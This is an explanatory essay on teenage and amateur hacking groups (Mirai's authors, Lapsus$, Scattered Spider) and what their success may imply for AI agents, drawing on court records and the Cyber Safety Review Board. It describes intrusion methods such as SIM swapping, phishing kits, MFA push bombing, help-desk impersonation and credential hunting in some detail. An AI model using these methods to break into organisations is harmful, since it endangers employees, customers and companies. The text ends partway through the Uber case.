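# Teenage and amateur hacking groups, and what their success implies for AI agents

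## Who the groups were and what they attacked

Between 2016 and 2026, small groups of teenagers and people in their early twenties broke into organizations with large security budgets or knocked them offline. Their victims included the chipmaker Nvidia, the casino operator MGM Resorts and Transport for London, the authority that runs the city's public transport. The fullest official study of such attacks is the *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private-sector specialists. Its chair and deputy chair wrote that "teenagers are compromising well-defended organizations". The Board asked how richly funded defences would hold up against a crime syndicate or a state if a loosely organized group with several juveniles in it could breach them so easily.

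The same question now arises for AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to plan and carry out a series of actions with tools, such as running code or browsing the web. The young hackers' record is a poor guide to what AI agents could do if the hackers succeeded through rare technical gifts, but a much better one if they succeeded mostly through nerve, patience and a few known tricks.

Most of the evidence comes from three cases: the people who wrote the Mirai software in 2016, the extortion group Lapsus$ in 2021 and 2022, and the hackers whom investigators have called Scattered Spider since 2022. Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider got into their targets' own systems. The Mirai group hijacked other people's devices and used them to flood its targets with traffic, which does not require entry into the target's systems.

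### The Mirai authors

Mirai was malicious software that took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers by trying factory-set passwords. A large group of hijacked devices that one operator controls is called a botnet. The operator can launch a denial-of-service attack by ordering all the devices to send traffic to one target at once until the target stops working.

Paras Jha of Fanwood, New Jersey, Josiah White of Washington, Pennsylvania, and Dalton Norman of Metairie, Louisiana, built the Mirai botnet in the summer and autumn of 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*. They were 21, 20 and 21 when they pleaded guilty in December 2017, so they were between 18 and 20 when they built it. Security Affairs reported from the plea agreements that White wrote the part that searched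 for devices, Jha built the core infrastructure and the remote control, and Norman developed new exploits (code that uses a software flaw).

FCW's *Mirai botnet perpetrators plead guilty* (2017) puts the number of infected devices at more than 300,000, while *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports a peak of 600,000. Jha posted the source code on a criminal forum in the autumn of 2016 and other criminals then ran their own versions, which may explain part of the gap. It also makes it harder to tell who carried out which attack. Mirai is best known for helping to cripple sites such as Netflix and Twitter late that year (The Washington Times, 2017), but the Justice Department's announcement of the pleas does not attribute that attack to the three men.

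Money was a large part of the motive. Digital Guardian's *Mirai IoT Botnet Co-Authors Plead Guilty* reports that Jha admitted to extorting victims by threatening to attack them, and to promoting Mirai on criminal message boards. He and Norman later infected over 100,000 more devices for advertising fraud. But Jha had been attacking Rutgers University's network since November 2014, when he was 17 or 18, at times taking its coursework portal offline for days. The U.S. Department of Justice gave no financial motive for those attacks.

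### Lapsus$

Lapsus$ was a loose extortion group based mainly in the UK and Brazil. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that it had 8 to 10 known members as of April 2022, several of them juveniles, and received no evidence tying it to any state. By some accounts, Lapsus$ grew out of two earlier groups, Cyberteam and Recursion Team. Cyberteam was a Portuguese-speaking group that defaced websites in Brazil, flooded them with traffic, and published politicians' private details. Recursion Team's specialties included SIM swapping, in which a criminal has a victim's phone number moved to his own SIM card to receive the victim's login codes.

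Unlike most extortionists, the group ran a public Telegram channel with tens of thousands of followers, where it announced its attacks, advertised for insiders at target companies and held polls on whom to attack next. In at least one case, the intruders lost their access because they boasted about it during the theft.

The Cyber Safety Review Board counted dozens of well-known companies and government agencies among the group's targets. It left most of them unnamed, but press reports it cites say the group claimed to have stolen or leaked data from Microsoft, Samsung and Nvidia. In December 2021, attackers disabled the website and several internal systems of Brazil's Ministry of Health and, by one account, deleted the country's entire database of COVID-19 vaccinations.

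The groups' motives are less clear. Lapsus$ claimed that profit was its only motive, but researchers told the Board that notoriety, amusement and, in the Brazilian case, hostility to the government's pandemic policy were also plausible. The group demanded payments but rarely followed up. The FBI had found no evidence that anyone paid it a ransom, though other experts told the Board that some victims had.

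The Board studied Lapsus$ together with other groups that used similar methods, and did not try to determine which attacks were really the work of Lapsus$. Its evidence includes a security firm's report on Scattered Spider, for example. Some organizations known to have been victims declined to take part. The study is therefore better evidence of how these groups worked than of how often they succeeded.

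### Scattered Spider and The Com

Scattered Spider is investigators' name for a shifting set of mostly young English-speaking hackers who deceive staff and help desks. Help Net Security's *Scattered Spider members jailed over Transport for London hack* (2026) describes how they phone a help desk posing as an employee who needs a new password, or phone an employee posing as the help desk.

Court cases give some idea of who they are. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*, by the security journalist Krebs (2026), lists a 24-year-old Briton, a 20-year-old from Florida, and three men aged 21 to 26 from Texas and North Carolina who still face charges. The two best documented are Thalha Jubair of East London and Owen Flowers of Walsall in the English Midlands, who were 18 and 17 when they broke into Transport for London in 2024. *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*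 (Krebs, 2025) reports that British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 in July 2025 over attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods. Prosecutors had charged no one with those attacks by July 2026, according to The Record's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced to 5.5 years*.

The known attacks began in the summer of 2022 with a campaign of fraudulent text messages that stole employees' logins at hundreds of companies. It led to intrusions at more than 130 organizations, including the password manager LastPass. In September 2023, an attack on MGM Resorts disabled room keys, slot machines and payment systems, and attackers allegedly stole customer data from Caesars Entertainment, according to ReadWrite's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced after hack linked to MGM*. Krebs reported that US prosecutors allege 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025 and at least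 $115 million in ransom payments, though no court has tested those totals.

It is also unclear what "the group" refers to. The UK's National Crime Agency calls Jubair and Flowers leading members. Prosecutors at their sentencing described Scattered Spider as a term coined by a security firm, and as more a pattern of behaviour than a defined group, though both defendants said they had links with it (Geo News, 2026). The prosecutors' description fits the evidence better. If it is right, the label covers anyone who works that way, and the $115 million is what a whole scene took over three years.

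That scene is known as The Com, a wider online community from which Lapsus$, Scattered Spider and similar groups drew their members (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Its participants meet on Telegram and Discord to trade techniques and find accomplices. Jubair's career shows how much these groups overlap. A court convicted him in 2023, while he was still a minor, for his part in the Lapsus$ attack on Nvidia, and the following year he was inside Transport for London's systems. According to Krebs, at 15 he had sold forged "emergency data requests", sent from hijacked police and government email accounts to trick technology companies into handing over customers' details. Some members of Lapsus$ used the same trick.

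The alleged ransoms suggest that money mattered more here than it had to Lapsus$. But the judge who sentenced Jubair and Flowers found them "primarily motivated by selfish bravado" (*R v Flowers and Jubair*, Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026). They had broadcast the break-in live to a small audience of fellow enthusiasts.

| Group | Years | Method | Best-known targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
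| Mirai authors | 2016 | Hijacked devices through factory-set passwords, then flooded targets | Internet infrastructure companies; Rutgers University (Jha's own attacks, 2014 to 2016) | Targets offline, for days at a time at Rutgers |
| Lapsus$ | 2021–2022 | Entered with stolen or bought logins, SIM swaps, and deceived or bribed staff | Nvidia, Microsoft, Samsung, Brazil's Ministry of Health | Source code leaked, data deleted; ransom payments disputed |
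| Scattered Spider | From 2022 | Entered through fake login pages, SIM swaps and deceived help desks | MGM Resorts, Caesars, Transport for London; linked to Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods | Casino outages; £29 million cost to Transport for London; at least $115 million in alleged ransoms |

These groups account for a small share of computer crime, but they stand out because of their victims. The National Crime Agency told Infosecurity Magazine that financially motivated criminals based abroad carry out the vast majority of attacks on the UK.

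### The way in through games and forums

According to some studies, adolescents begin hacking between the ages of 10 and 15. The Cyber Safety Review Board described a common route into hacking that begins when children who play online games look for ways to cheat. They swap tips and cheats on forums, where they also learn the programming that cheats require, and criminals recruit openly on some of these forums. Games that let players build and trade freely are a further draw because children can find ways to turn the game's currency into real money without adult supervision. One researcher had seen posts about breaking into networks by a future member of Lapsus$ who was then 11 or 12.

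The Board added that criminal gangs exploit the lighter penalties that minors face, letting them take the legal consequences for adults in the background. It based this on older studies, press articles and interviews with unnamed researchers, and claimed only that some members of Lapsus$ and related groups "seem to have followed this path". In the one case where a court considered the idea, the judge rejected it. The barrister for Jubair, who began offending at 14, argued that he had been groomed from a young age like a modern Oliver Twist. The judge called it "a Faganless crime", referring to the man who trains the child thieves in Dickens's novel, according to LBC's *TfL cyber-criminals behind 'Britain’s biggest transport hack' jailed for 11 years*.

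### What "amateur" means here

People who call these hackers amateurs may mean that they were young, as the ages above show, or that they belonged to no professional organization. As far as anyone has shown, no intelligence service or company trained or directed them. They still relied on outside help, buying from a criminal market in which specialists called initial access brokers sell working access to an organization's systems.

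"Amateur" may also mean unskilled, and the sources disagree about whether the attackers were. Antonakakis and colleagues concluded from Mirai that "novice malicious techniques" can threaten some of the best-defended targets. The judge in the Transport for London case called the offending highly sophisticated, although he said so while weighing how blameworthy it was. The Cyber Safety Review Board described simple methods and other people's tools, often combined with advanced technical knowledge.

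The most prized flaws in this field are zero-days, which have no patch when someone first exploits them, so even a diligent company has no fix to install. Finding one usually takes real expertise, or the money to buy it. Researchers saw no zero-days in the attacks that the Board studied. Every flaw they observed was well known and had a patch available. Mirai's creators did look for undisclosed flaws as well as known ones, but the software spread by guessing passwords.

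### How a company login works

The intruders had no secret flaws to exploit, so they mostly used credentials to get in, as employees do. A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer, such as a password, a digital key or a session token, which is a small piece of data that keeps a person logged in from page to page. Many companies use single sign-on, where one login opens email, files, chat and everything else the employee is allowed to use, so anyone who steals that login can get the same access.

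Because passwords leak, most large companies also use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. This may be a code sent by text message, a prompt that the employee approves on a phone, or a small hardware key that plugs into the computer. Some of these are much stronger than others. A text message goes to whoever controls the phone number, which is why criminals pay for SIM swaps, and a tired employee can approve a prompt they didn't request. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that hardware keys held up best.

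People lose their phones and forget their passwords, so every company needs a way to let them back in. This is the job of the help desk, which is often staffed by outside contractors who have never met the callers they help. If a caller successfully poses as an employee, the help desk worker can reset that employee's password and register the caller's phone. The caller then has both things needed to log in as the employee. Getting into a system by deceiving, pressuring or bribing the people who run it is called social engineering, and it doesn't require a flaw in the software.

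An ordinary login usually gives access only to what one employee needs. Administrators can also create accounts, reset other people's passwords, read almost anything and switch off the security tools. An intruder therefore has to get any working login first, then use it to gain an administrator's rights. The Board found that because stolen logins were on sale, a low-skill attack could begin for a few thousand dollars and still work against a well-defended organization.

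## Getting a working login: stolen passwords, hijacked phone numbers and deceived staff

The groups often got an employee's password and second proof of identity in different ways, and they could pay someone else to supply either.

### Buying a password

The easiest way to get a password was to buy it. The Cyber Safety Review Board called initial access brokers and the trade in stolen logins "highly effective means of initial entry". Some of the logins for sale come from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords from an infected computer and send them to a criminal. The computer's owner may not notice anything.

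Brokers also get access by deceiving staff, paying insiders, exploiting software flaws and finding remote-access services with guessable passwords, and they resell lists of passwords from earlier breaches. A buyer needs a seller and money, but none of these skills. Some of the groups that the Board studied paid brokers with cryptocurrency they had stolen or extorted from other victims. Groups also asked for logins directly on criminal forums, and Lapsus$ did so on its public Telegram channel.

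This trade works because anyone can use a stolen password. Companies allow logins from unfamiliar computers because employees work from home, from hotels and on new laptops, so someone who enters a correct password on an unfamiliar computer is usually a real employee. Security software looks for implausible logins, such as one from London followed an hour later by one from São Paulo. The groups got around this check by routing their connections through commercial services with servers near the target, or through home internet connections.

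The login on sale may also belong to a supplier. Large companies pay outside firms to handle customer support, data entry, software development and even security. Those firms need access to their clients' systems, and one firm may serve many clients. The FBI told the Board that it had seen a wide variety of groups target suppliers in this way since 2019. Some companies had left suppliers out of their risk planning, so they were guarding their employees' logins but not the contractors' logins that gave access to the same systems.

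A criminal who supplies others can cause a lot of damage. A court in Indiana sentenced Aleksei Volkov, a Russian citizen, to 81 months in prison for helping several groups carry out dozens of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*, the attacks caused over $9 million in actual losses, and the intended losses were over $24 million. One of the groups was Yanluowang, which reportedly had connections with members of Lapsus$.

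Buying stolen logins lets a newcomer skip the hardest part of the job, but it carries some risk. In 2023, police in several countries disrupted Genesis Market, a criminal marketplace, and arrested many of its users.

### Fake login pages

If nobody was selling the right login, the groups could trick an employee into handing it over. They copied the company's login page, put it at a web address close to the real one, and sent employees a link by email or text message. Anyone who typed a username and password into the page gave both to the attackers. This took more work than buying a login, because the attackers needed employees' phone numbers or email addresses, a convincing copy of the page, and a reason for the employee to log in at that moment.

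The trick exploits employees' habit of following links and logging in, which their own companies teach them. Single sign-on sends employees through the same login page repeatedly, and employers and their contractors do send out links to work websites. An employee who questioned every such request would get little done. Checking is even harder on a phone, which shows less of a web address than a computer does.

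The Board described ready-made kits that let some of the fake pages capture session tokens as well as passwords. A website issues a session token after the employee has passed its login checks, so a thief who copies the token may be able to use the account without passing them. This means a second proof of identity doesn't always protect someone who logs in through a fake page.

In other cases, the attackers persuaded employees to download the kind of remote-control software that IT departments use to fix computers. The attackers could then work from the employee's own machine. This request was also believable because real support staff make the same one.

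### Hijacked phone numbers

Phone companies must be able to move a number to a new SIM card because customers lose, break and replace their phones. To carry out a SIM swap, an attacker needs the victim's name and phone number, some of the account details the phone company holds, and a way to get the number moved. Lapsus$ took over the accounts of phone company employees and contractors, then made the swaps itself with the company's customer-management tools, so it didn't have to persuade a shop assistant each time. Stolen shop equipment may have been another route. The Board recommended that phone companies find ways to detect stolen shop tablets and wipe them remotely.

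A hijacked phone number lets an attacker receive login codes, and with many online services it can also replace the password. These services let customers who have forgotten their password back in by sending a link or code to their phone. Lapsus$ used these recovery procedures as well as ordinary logins to take over accounts.

The Board found that attackers had used SIM swaps to get their first access to target organizations in several instances, and that criminals ran a lucrative market in these swaps. It blamed a "collective failure" to account for the risks of sending codes by text message and voice call. Companies stayed with these codes because stronger methods were harder to use and to fit into the way people worked.

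Lapsus$ also gained access to an American phone company's systems and tried to take over the phone accounts of FBI and Defense Department staff. The attempt failed because those accounts had extra protections, so at least one phone company already knew how to make a swap harder for some of its customers. The evidence is a set of screenshots that members of the group shared among themselves and a journalist later published, which makes it better than the group's public boasts.

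### Forged emergency requests

Lapsus$ got some of the personal details it needed for SIM swaps by impersonating the police. US law lets a phone or internet company hand over a customer's records immediately when a government body reports an emergency that threatens someone's life. The procedure exists because police looking for a kidnapped child, for example, may not have time for the usual paperwork. Companies explain on their websites how officials should send these requests, so impostors can read the instructions too.

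The forgers copied official logos and crests into their requests. The employee who receives a request has to weigh the risk that delaying a real one could lead to a death against the risk of giving a stranger's private details to a criminal.

Real requests can also come from a great many places. Security researchers told the Board they were tracking at least 112 internet domains that attackers had used to send forged requests, including some belonging to law enforcement agencies outside the United States. An employee at a technology company can't know every police force in the world, and a message from a hijacked police account comes from a real police address.

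Some forgers also used the details to take over a person's online accounts, look for private photographs, and extort the person. The Board described the forged requests as a known tactic, but a relatively recent one among criminals.

### Approval requests sent until someone accepts

Approving each login through a prompt on the phone defeats a SIM swap because it doesn't rely on text messages. But an attacker who has the password can try to log in over and over, sending the employee a new prompt each time, in the hope that the employee eventually approves one. Security specialists call this "push bombing" or "MFA fatigue".

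The Board reported that the requests sometimes came late at night or at other inconvenient times, possibly to make the employee more likely to accept one. In a few cases, the attackers also posed as the help desk in a chat message and encouraged the employee to approve the request, giving an innocent explanation for what should have looked like an attack.

Companies adopted approval requests because pressing a button is quicker than copying out a code. But that speed also makes them unsafe, because an employee who approves several genuine requests a day learns to press the button without thinking. An attacker also needs only one approval, however many false requests the employee refuses.

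Scattered Spider used the same method. The FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed it among the group's techniques, along with SIM swaps and impersonating IT staff, as Jeffrey reported in *Teen hacker from notorious Scattered Spider ring sentenced to 10 years*.

### Calls to the help desk

The methods described so far depend on an employee's mistake, a phone company's weakness or which stolen logins are for sale. An attacker who calls the help desk may not need any of these, because the person who answers can reset both the password and the second proof of identity.

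The caller mainly needs information. The groups collected employees' profile pictures and learned how the company's departments related to each other, which outside firms it worked with and how it handled routine business. They also gathered answers to help desks' security questions. These questions are a poor test because they ask for facts about a person's life, which other people may know and the person can't change after a leak.

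*Scotsman pleads guilty in $8 million crypto theft* (Security Point Break, 2026) quotes a 2023 Microsoft warning that Scattered Spider researched an organization to choose whom to impersonate, and that its callers mimicked that person's "idiolect", or individual way of speaking. The callers then persuaded technical administrators to reset the person's password and second proof of identity. This takes skill, though the skill has little to do with computers. According to the Board, most of the groups in its study used such deception extensively, in several languages, and stayed in direct contact with employees throughout an attack.

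This weakness is hard to remove because resets are for people who can't prove their identity in the normal way. A real employee who has lost a phone and forgotten a password sounds much like an impostor claiming the same. If a help desk worker turns away too many callers, real employees are left unable to work.

Scattered Spider seems to have relied on these calls more over time. In 2025, the FBI, CISA and agencies in Canada, the UK and Australia warned that the group had moved to more advanced deception. According to TechRadar's *US judge sentences Scattered Spider member sentenced to 10 years in prison*, the group now mostly impersonated employees to get help desks to reset passwords and transfer the second proof to a device the attackers controlled. Help desks are useful targets because one worker can open the accounts of everyone the desk serves, while an ordinary employee can give away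 only one account.

### Paid insiders

Some of the groups paid the target's employees and contractors to help them. These insiders handed over their logins, approved login requests that the attackers had triggered, or used their own access to do what the attackers wanted.

Lapsus$ advertised for insiders at several phone companies, offering as much as $20,000 a week to carry out SIM swaps. That would come to more than $1 million a year, far more than most people who handle customers' phone accounts earn. Lapsus$ may not have paid that much, since it often failed to follow up even its own ransom demands. Still, the size of the offer shows how much the group valued a reliable supply of SIM swaps.

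A phone company can't prevent an insider's fraudulent swaps by checking identities more carefully, because the insider is who he claims to be and his password and second proof of identity are genuine. The company gave him access so that he could move customers' numbers to new phones, and he uses the same tools for a fraudulent swap as for an honest one.

### Known flaws, and no zero-days

A few of the groups got in through software flaws instead. They used a search engine that lists internet-connected devices to find vulnerable organizations, and sometimes shared what they found in online forums. Several groups could then use an opening that only one of them had found.

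One of the Board's two examples was a flaw in ForgeRock's login-management software, which let an attacker into a victim's cloud systems and gave him greater rights there. The other was a flaw in WSO2 servers, which let an attacker place his own tools on a machine and keep his access to it. Both flaws were publicly known and had patches, but a patch protects only the organizations that install it, and a large organization may have thousands of systems to update, including forgotten ones. The groups also exploited mistakes in how organizations had set up their software.

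Researchers saw no zero-days, but an attack that investigators don't fully understand could have used an unknown flaw. Still, the finding fits what else is known about these groups. Zero-days lose much of their value once defenders notice them, so a group that could buy a password or phone a help desk had little reason to use one.

### The text-message campaign of 2021 to 2023

The best-documented campaign to combine these methods is the one for which Tyler Buchanan of Dundee, Scotland, went to prison. Buchanan was 19 and working from his parents' home when the campaign began in 2021, according to Știrile ProTV's *Mesajul cu care un hacker britanic, de 24 de ani, a reușit*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's coverage. His partners were other English-speaking hackers in the United States and Britain.

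The defendant admitted that the group sent hundreds of text messages to a target company's employees, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *British National Pleads Guilty to Hacking into Companies*. The messages appeared to come from the company or one of its outside suppliers, and they linked to fake copies of their websites. One message, as summarized by Știrile ProTV, told the employee that their account was about to expire and that they had to log in at once or lose access to work applications.

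A kit behind the fake pages captured whatever employees typed and sent it to a Telegram channel that Buchanan ran with one other person. The logins arrived automatically while the messages were still going out. The group used them to enter the companies' systems and copy confidential documents, along with names, email addresses, phone numbers and more logins.

The group got into the companies with employees' passwords. Much of the value of these break-ins came from the companies' records, which the group used to work out which individuals held cryptocurrency and how to get into their accounts. When an account asked for a code, the group got it through a SIM swap. Then it took the money.

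This helps explain why the targets included phone companies, outsourcing firms, cryptocurrency businesses, video game companies and firms that send messages on behalf of others. A phone company's systems can help with SIM swaps, and a cryptocurrency company's records show which customers are worth robbing. *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme* (Martin, 2026) lists Coinbase, Twilio, Mailchimp and LastPass among the victims in the charges. Twilio, which provides communication tools to other businesses, was breached in July 2022. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminal Linked to Notorious Scattered Spider Gang Gets 10-Year Sentence*, the journalist Brian Krebs has described Noah Urban of Florida, one of Buchanan's co-defendants, as a core member of the group behind that breach.

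The sources disagree about how much the group took, but the safest figure for the campaign itself is the authorities' total of more than $11.6 million. They had reached that total by the time Buchanan was sentenced, while he admitted to the theft of at least $8 million. The largest single loss was $1.67 million, in December 2022. KrebsOnSecurity puts the total in the tens of millions. According to The Record, prosecutors estimated losses of between $9.5 million and $25 million for Urban alone, and he agreed to repay more than $13 million to 59 people. But his agreement also covered a separate case in Florida and some victims with no connection to the crimes he admitted.

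The number of companies is also a minimum. Buchanan admitted to defrauding "at least a dozen", whereas researchers have linked the wider group to more than 130 breaches. A guilty plea lists only what a defendant has agreed to admit, which may be much less than what happened. Buchanan's plea covers September 2021 to April 2023, a longer period than most accounts of the campaign. The best-known wave of messages came in the summer of 2022.

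None of the techniques in the plea was new or rare. The difficult part was keeping the whole chain running, from the messages to the final theft, and the researchers who followed the group credit it with doing so. Allison Nixon of the security firm Unit 221B called Buchanan's group extremely sophisticated and organized. CyberScoop's *Scottish man pleads guilty to attack spree that created Scattered Spider’s notoriety* quotes another researcher as saying that Buchanan "was the glue that held this gang together".

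Buchanan's security was much worse than his planning. In early 2023, rival hackers who wanted his cryptocurrency published his identity and home address. According to researchers and journalists, attackers then assaulted him at home and threatened him with a blowtorch, and he fled to Canada for a time. In April 2023, Scottish police searched his bedroom at the FBI's request. They found files on numerous victim companies, the names and addresses of individual victims, and one victim's login details and the secret phrases that control a cryptocurrency wallet. The FBI had searched Urban's home in Florida the month before and seized about $2.9 million in cryptocurrency.

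Police arrested Buchanan at Palma airport in Spain in June 2024, more than a year after the search. He pleaded guilty in California in April 2026, and in November a judge sentenced him to six years. Urban is serving ten years. The three other defendants received sentences of 24 to 45 months, Martin reports.

### MGM Resorts and Caesars

The attack on MGM Resorts in September 2023 paralysed parts of Las Vegas for days and cost MGM an estimated $100 million, according to Martin. It is far more famous than the text-message campaign, but there is less evidence about how it worked.

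That $100 million is more than eight times what Buchanan's group stole from individuals in about a year and a half, but it is what the victim lost, not what the attackers gained. A casino that can't open its hotel rooms or take payments loses money every hour, whether or not anyone pays a ransom. An intruder who can stop a company from working may therefore do far more harm than one who copies its files, even if both got in with the same kind of login.

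ReadWrite attributes the attack to Scattered Spider and says the breach of Caesars Entertainment was part of the same campaign, but it doesn't identify the method used at either casino. The group may have deceived help desk staff. This is an inference from its usual methods, though Microsoft did warn about such calls the same year.

It is also unclear who carried out the attack. Martin includes MGM among the targets that prosecutors charged Buchanan and his four co-defendants with attacking, but the dates make this doubtful. The conspiracy that Buchanan admitted ended in April 2023, five months before the MGM attack, and the U.S. Justice Department didn't mention the casino when it announced his plea. By September, investigators had searched Buchanan's and Urban's homes.

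The connection between the five men charged and the MGM attack may rest on little more than the group's name. When prosecutors unsealed the charges, a Justice Department spokesperson confirmed that the men were part of Scattered Spider, which The Record describes as responsible for the attack. But belonging to such a loose network doesn't show that a person took part in any particular attack. The arrest of a 17-year-old in the UK is a more direct lead, because KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes it as part of a joint investigation with the FBI into the MGM hack.

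## From one account to the whole company

An intruder who logged in as an ordinary employee usually still needed administrator rights to copy a company's source code or shut down its systems. The groups often got those rights by reading what that account could already access.

Microsoft (2022) tracked Lapsus$ across several victims, including Microsoft itself. It found that the intruders first used a free program to list every user and group on the network. The list showed them which accounts probably had broad access. They then looked for the passwords to those accounts in document libraries, chat channels, code stores and the ticket systems where staff report faults. Companies let employees search many of these places because employees need them to do their jobs.

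The Cyber Safety Review Board also blamed companies' practice of writing down their procedures and discussing them in shared channels. Good documentation helps an intruder using a new engineer's account just as much as it helps the engineer.

### Passwords and keys that staff had left behind

The Board said intruders commonly gained greater rights by searching for badly stored credentials. Its examples include administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet, keys to an Amazon cloud account in the workplace chat program Slack, and a powerful login written into a script in a shared folder. Intruders also collected passwords that employees had saved in their web browsers.

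Staff have practical reasons for leaving passwords in such places. CyberArk, which sells software for guarding administrators' passwords, explained how passwords end up in scripts, small programs that automate routine jobs. A script that makes a backup every night has to log in when nobody is there to type the password, so its author writes the password into the script. Anyone who can open the script can then read it. Changing the password could break the script, so people tend not to change it.

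The best-known examples are less well supported than the general finding. The Board's accounts of the spreadsheet and the Slack keys come from press reports about the break-in at Okta, and the company that owned the spreadsheet denies that it contained any passwords. The story about the script, from the Uber case, came from the attackers. But the Board also interviewed organizations that had been through such attacks, and Microsoft saw Lapsus$ search for credentials at one victim after another. There is little doubt that the method was common, even if some of the famous stories about it are wrong.

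When a search turned up nothing, the intruders could ask someone. In some cases, Lapsus$ phoned the help desk and tried to get an administrator's password reset. Microsoft noted that some companies let outsourced help desks raise an account's rights, so a single successful call could give intruders most of the access they wanted. Intruders also posed as colleagues on the company's chat system. Employees who have learned to distrust strange emails have little reason to suspect a chat message from a colleague's real account.

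### Tools that administrators use every day

An intruder with an administrator's password can do a lot with the programs that administrators already use. According to the Board, the groups generally didn't write their own tools. They used well-known ones built by others, or programs already on the victim's computers. Security specialists call using programs already there "living off the land".

Hackers who use programs that came with Windows are harder to catch because security software has traditionally looked for files it recognizes as malicious. The Windows programs are not among those files, and a company that blocked them might stop its own IT department from working.

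Windows includes a maintenance program for the database that holds the scrambled passwords of everyone on the network. Once Lapsus$ had an administrator's rights, it used this program to copy the whole database. Other intruders used a cloud provider's diagnostic features to copy entire machines, or kept control of computers through the remote-support software that help desks use. Some created their own accounts, which would still work after the company found and reset the stolen one.

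In the worst cases that Microsoft described, Lapsus$ took over a company's entire cloud system. The intruders made themselves top-level administrators, arranged to receive a copy of all the company's email, and removed every other administrator, which locked the company out of its own systems. A real administrator may have good reason to create an account, redirect mail or remove a colleague's rights, so the software allows all three.

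A log records which account did something and when, but it can't show who was at the keyboard. Microsoft warned that some of the group's activity "might seem consistent with standard user behavior". It compared spotting these intruders to catching a dishonest employee, but with less time to do it. Software can flag unusual behavior, such as an account suddenly searching many document sites for sensitive material, but somebody has to act on the warning before the intruder finishes. The Board remarked on the speed of the attacks and said that some appeared automated.

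A few groups also had more advanced tools, including some for disabling security software. But most of the tools the Board listed were free, commercially available or already installed.

Attackers still work this way. Microsoft (2026) described an attacker it calls Storm-2949, who used compromised user accounts to search victims' cloud storage soon after getting in, mainly for IT documents about how staff connect to the company's network from outside. Microsoft interpreted this as a search for a way from the cloud accounts into the company's own computers.

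### Known flaws in systems behind the login

Companies also run many programs that can be reached only from inside the network. An outsider with an employee's login can get to these programs, so their being internal is not a good reason to treat their flaws as less urgent than flaws in a public website.

Lapsus$ looked for unpatched internal servers running JIRA, GitLab and Confluence, which companies use to track faults, store code and share documents. After breaking into a server, the group searched it for the login of an account with greater rights, so the flaw was often just another way to find a credential. The Board's other examples of flaws include three known ones in Microsoft's email servers and two in Windows that gave an intruder greater rights on a single computer.

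The most valuable internal system is usually Active Directory, the Windows directory of a company's users, computers and permissions. An intruder who controls it can reset passwords and grant himself access to nearly everything that relies on it. One security company told the Board that an estimated 40 to 60 percent of Lapsus$ compromises involved exploiting Active Directory.

That is a rough figure from a single company, and the Board didn't say how many cases it covers. The word "exploiting" is also ambiguous. The Board gives the estimate in a passage about unpatched flaws, but the company may also have counted intruders who copied the directory with a stolen administrator's password, which requires no flaw. The estimate is good evidence that Lapsus$ often targeted the directory, but weaker evidence that it got in because of missing patches.

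### Okta: an attack through a supplier's contractor

Okta sells a login service that other companies' employees use to reach their work applications. It had roughly 15,000 customers in early 2022, judging by its own percentages, so an intruder who could reset logins at Okta might get into many companies.

Lapsus$ reached Okta through Sitel, an outsourcing company whose staff answered support requests from Okta's customers. After getting into Sitel's network, it took over a support engineer's computer that was logged in to Okta's tools, and through them it could reach Okta's customers. The Board called this a "creative three-stage supply chain attack" and said that the customers were the real target.

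The intruders had access to Sitel's network from January 16 to 21, 2022, according to the forensic firm that investigated. The security researcher Bill Demirkapi published a leaked timeline with more detail, which he attributed to the investigators Mandiant. The Record's *Sitel blames Okta breach on ‘legacy’ network from acquisition* (2022) summarizes it. The intruders exploited a known Windows flaw, got past the security software with tools that anyone could download, and ran a popular program for copying passwords. They also opened a spreadsheet whose name suggested it held administrators' passwords, and then created their own accounts. If the timeline is right, they used all three routes within a few days.

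VentureBeat reported that Okta did not dispute the document and said it "appears to be" part of the incident report. In its *Response Regarding the Lapsus$ Breach*, Sitel Group (2022) disputed how people had interpreted it, saying that the spreadsheet listed account names and the dates of password changes but no passwords, and that it played no part in the attack. Sitel had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also knew what was in the file, and the file's name alone doesn't show whether Sitel was right.

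On January 20, Okta received an alert that someone in an unfamiliar location had tried to add a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account. The engineer didn't approve the login request, so the attempt failed, and Okta suspended the account 70 minutes after the alert. But the intruders were also controlling the engineer's computer remotely. Okta (2022) compared this to a stranger sitting down at a laptop left open in a coffee shop, which the stranger can use without the password.

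Two months later, on March 22, Lapsus$ published screenshots from that computer. Okta had received only a summary of the investigation a few days earlier, and it got the full report after the screenshots came out. It then announced that the attack might have affected as many as 366 customers, about 2.5 percent of the total. To get that number, Okta went through more than 125,000 log entries and counted every customer whose systems any Sitel employee had opened in those five days. This was a worst case, because nearly all of that activity could have been ordinary support work.

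The final count of affected customers was two. A second forensic firm, which Okta had hired, concluded that the intruders controlled one computer for 25 consecutive minutes on January 21. In that time they opened the two customers' accounts in the support tool and looked at some information in Slack and JIRA. Okta (2022) reported in April that they failed to reset any passwords or second proofs of identity, or to change any settings. Support engineers could not create users or download customer databases in any case.

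Okta chose and paid the firm, so the finding isn't neutral. But it is specific, and Okta had told the two customers, who could have contradicted it. The case shows that an intruder can get far through a chain of suppliers but may be able to do little at the end if the last account has narrow rights. Okta ended its relationship with Sitel. It is unknown how many of Sitel's other clients the attack affected.

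### Uber: from a purchased password to an administrator's rights

The intruder who entered Uber in September 2022 got much further. Uber said in its *Security update* (2022) that he had probably bought a contractor's password on a criminal market after malware stole it from the contractor's own device. He then triggered login approval requests until the contractor accepted one.

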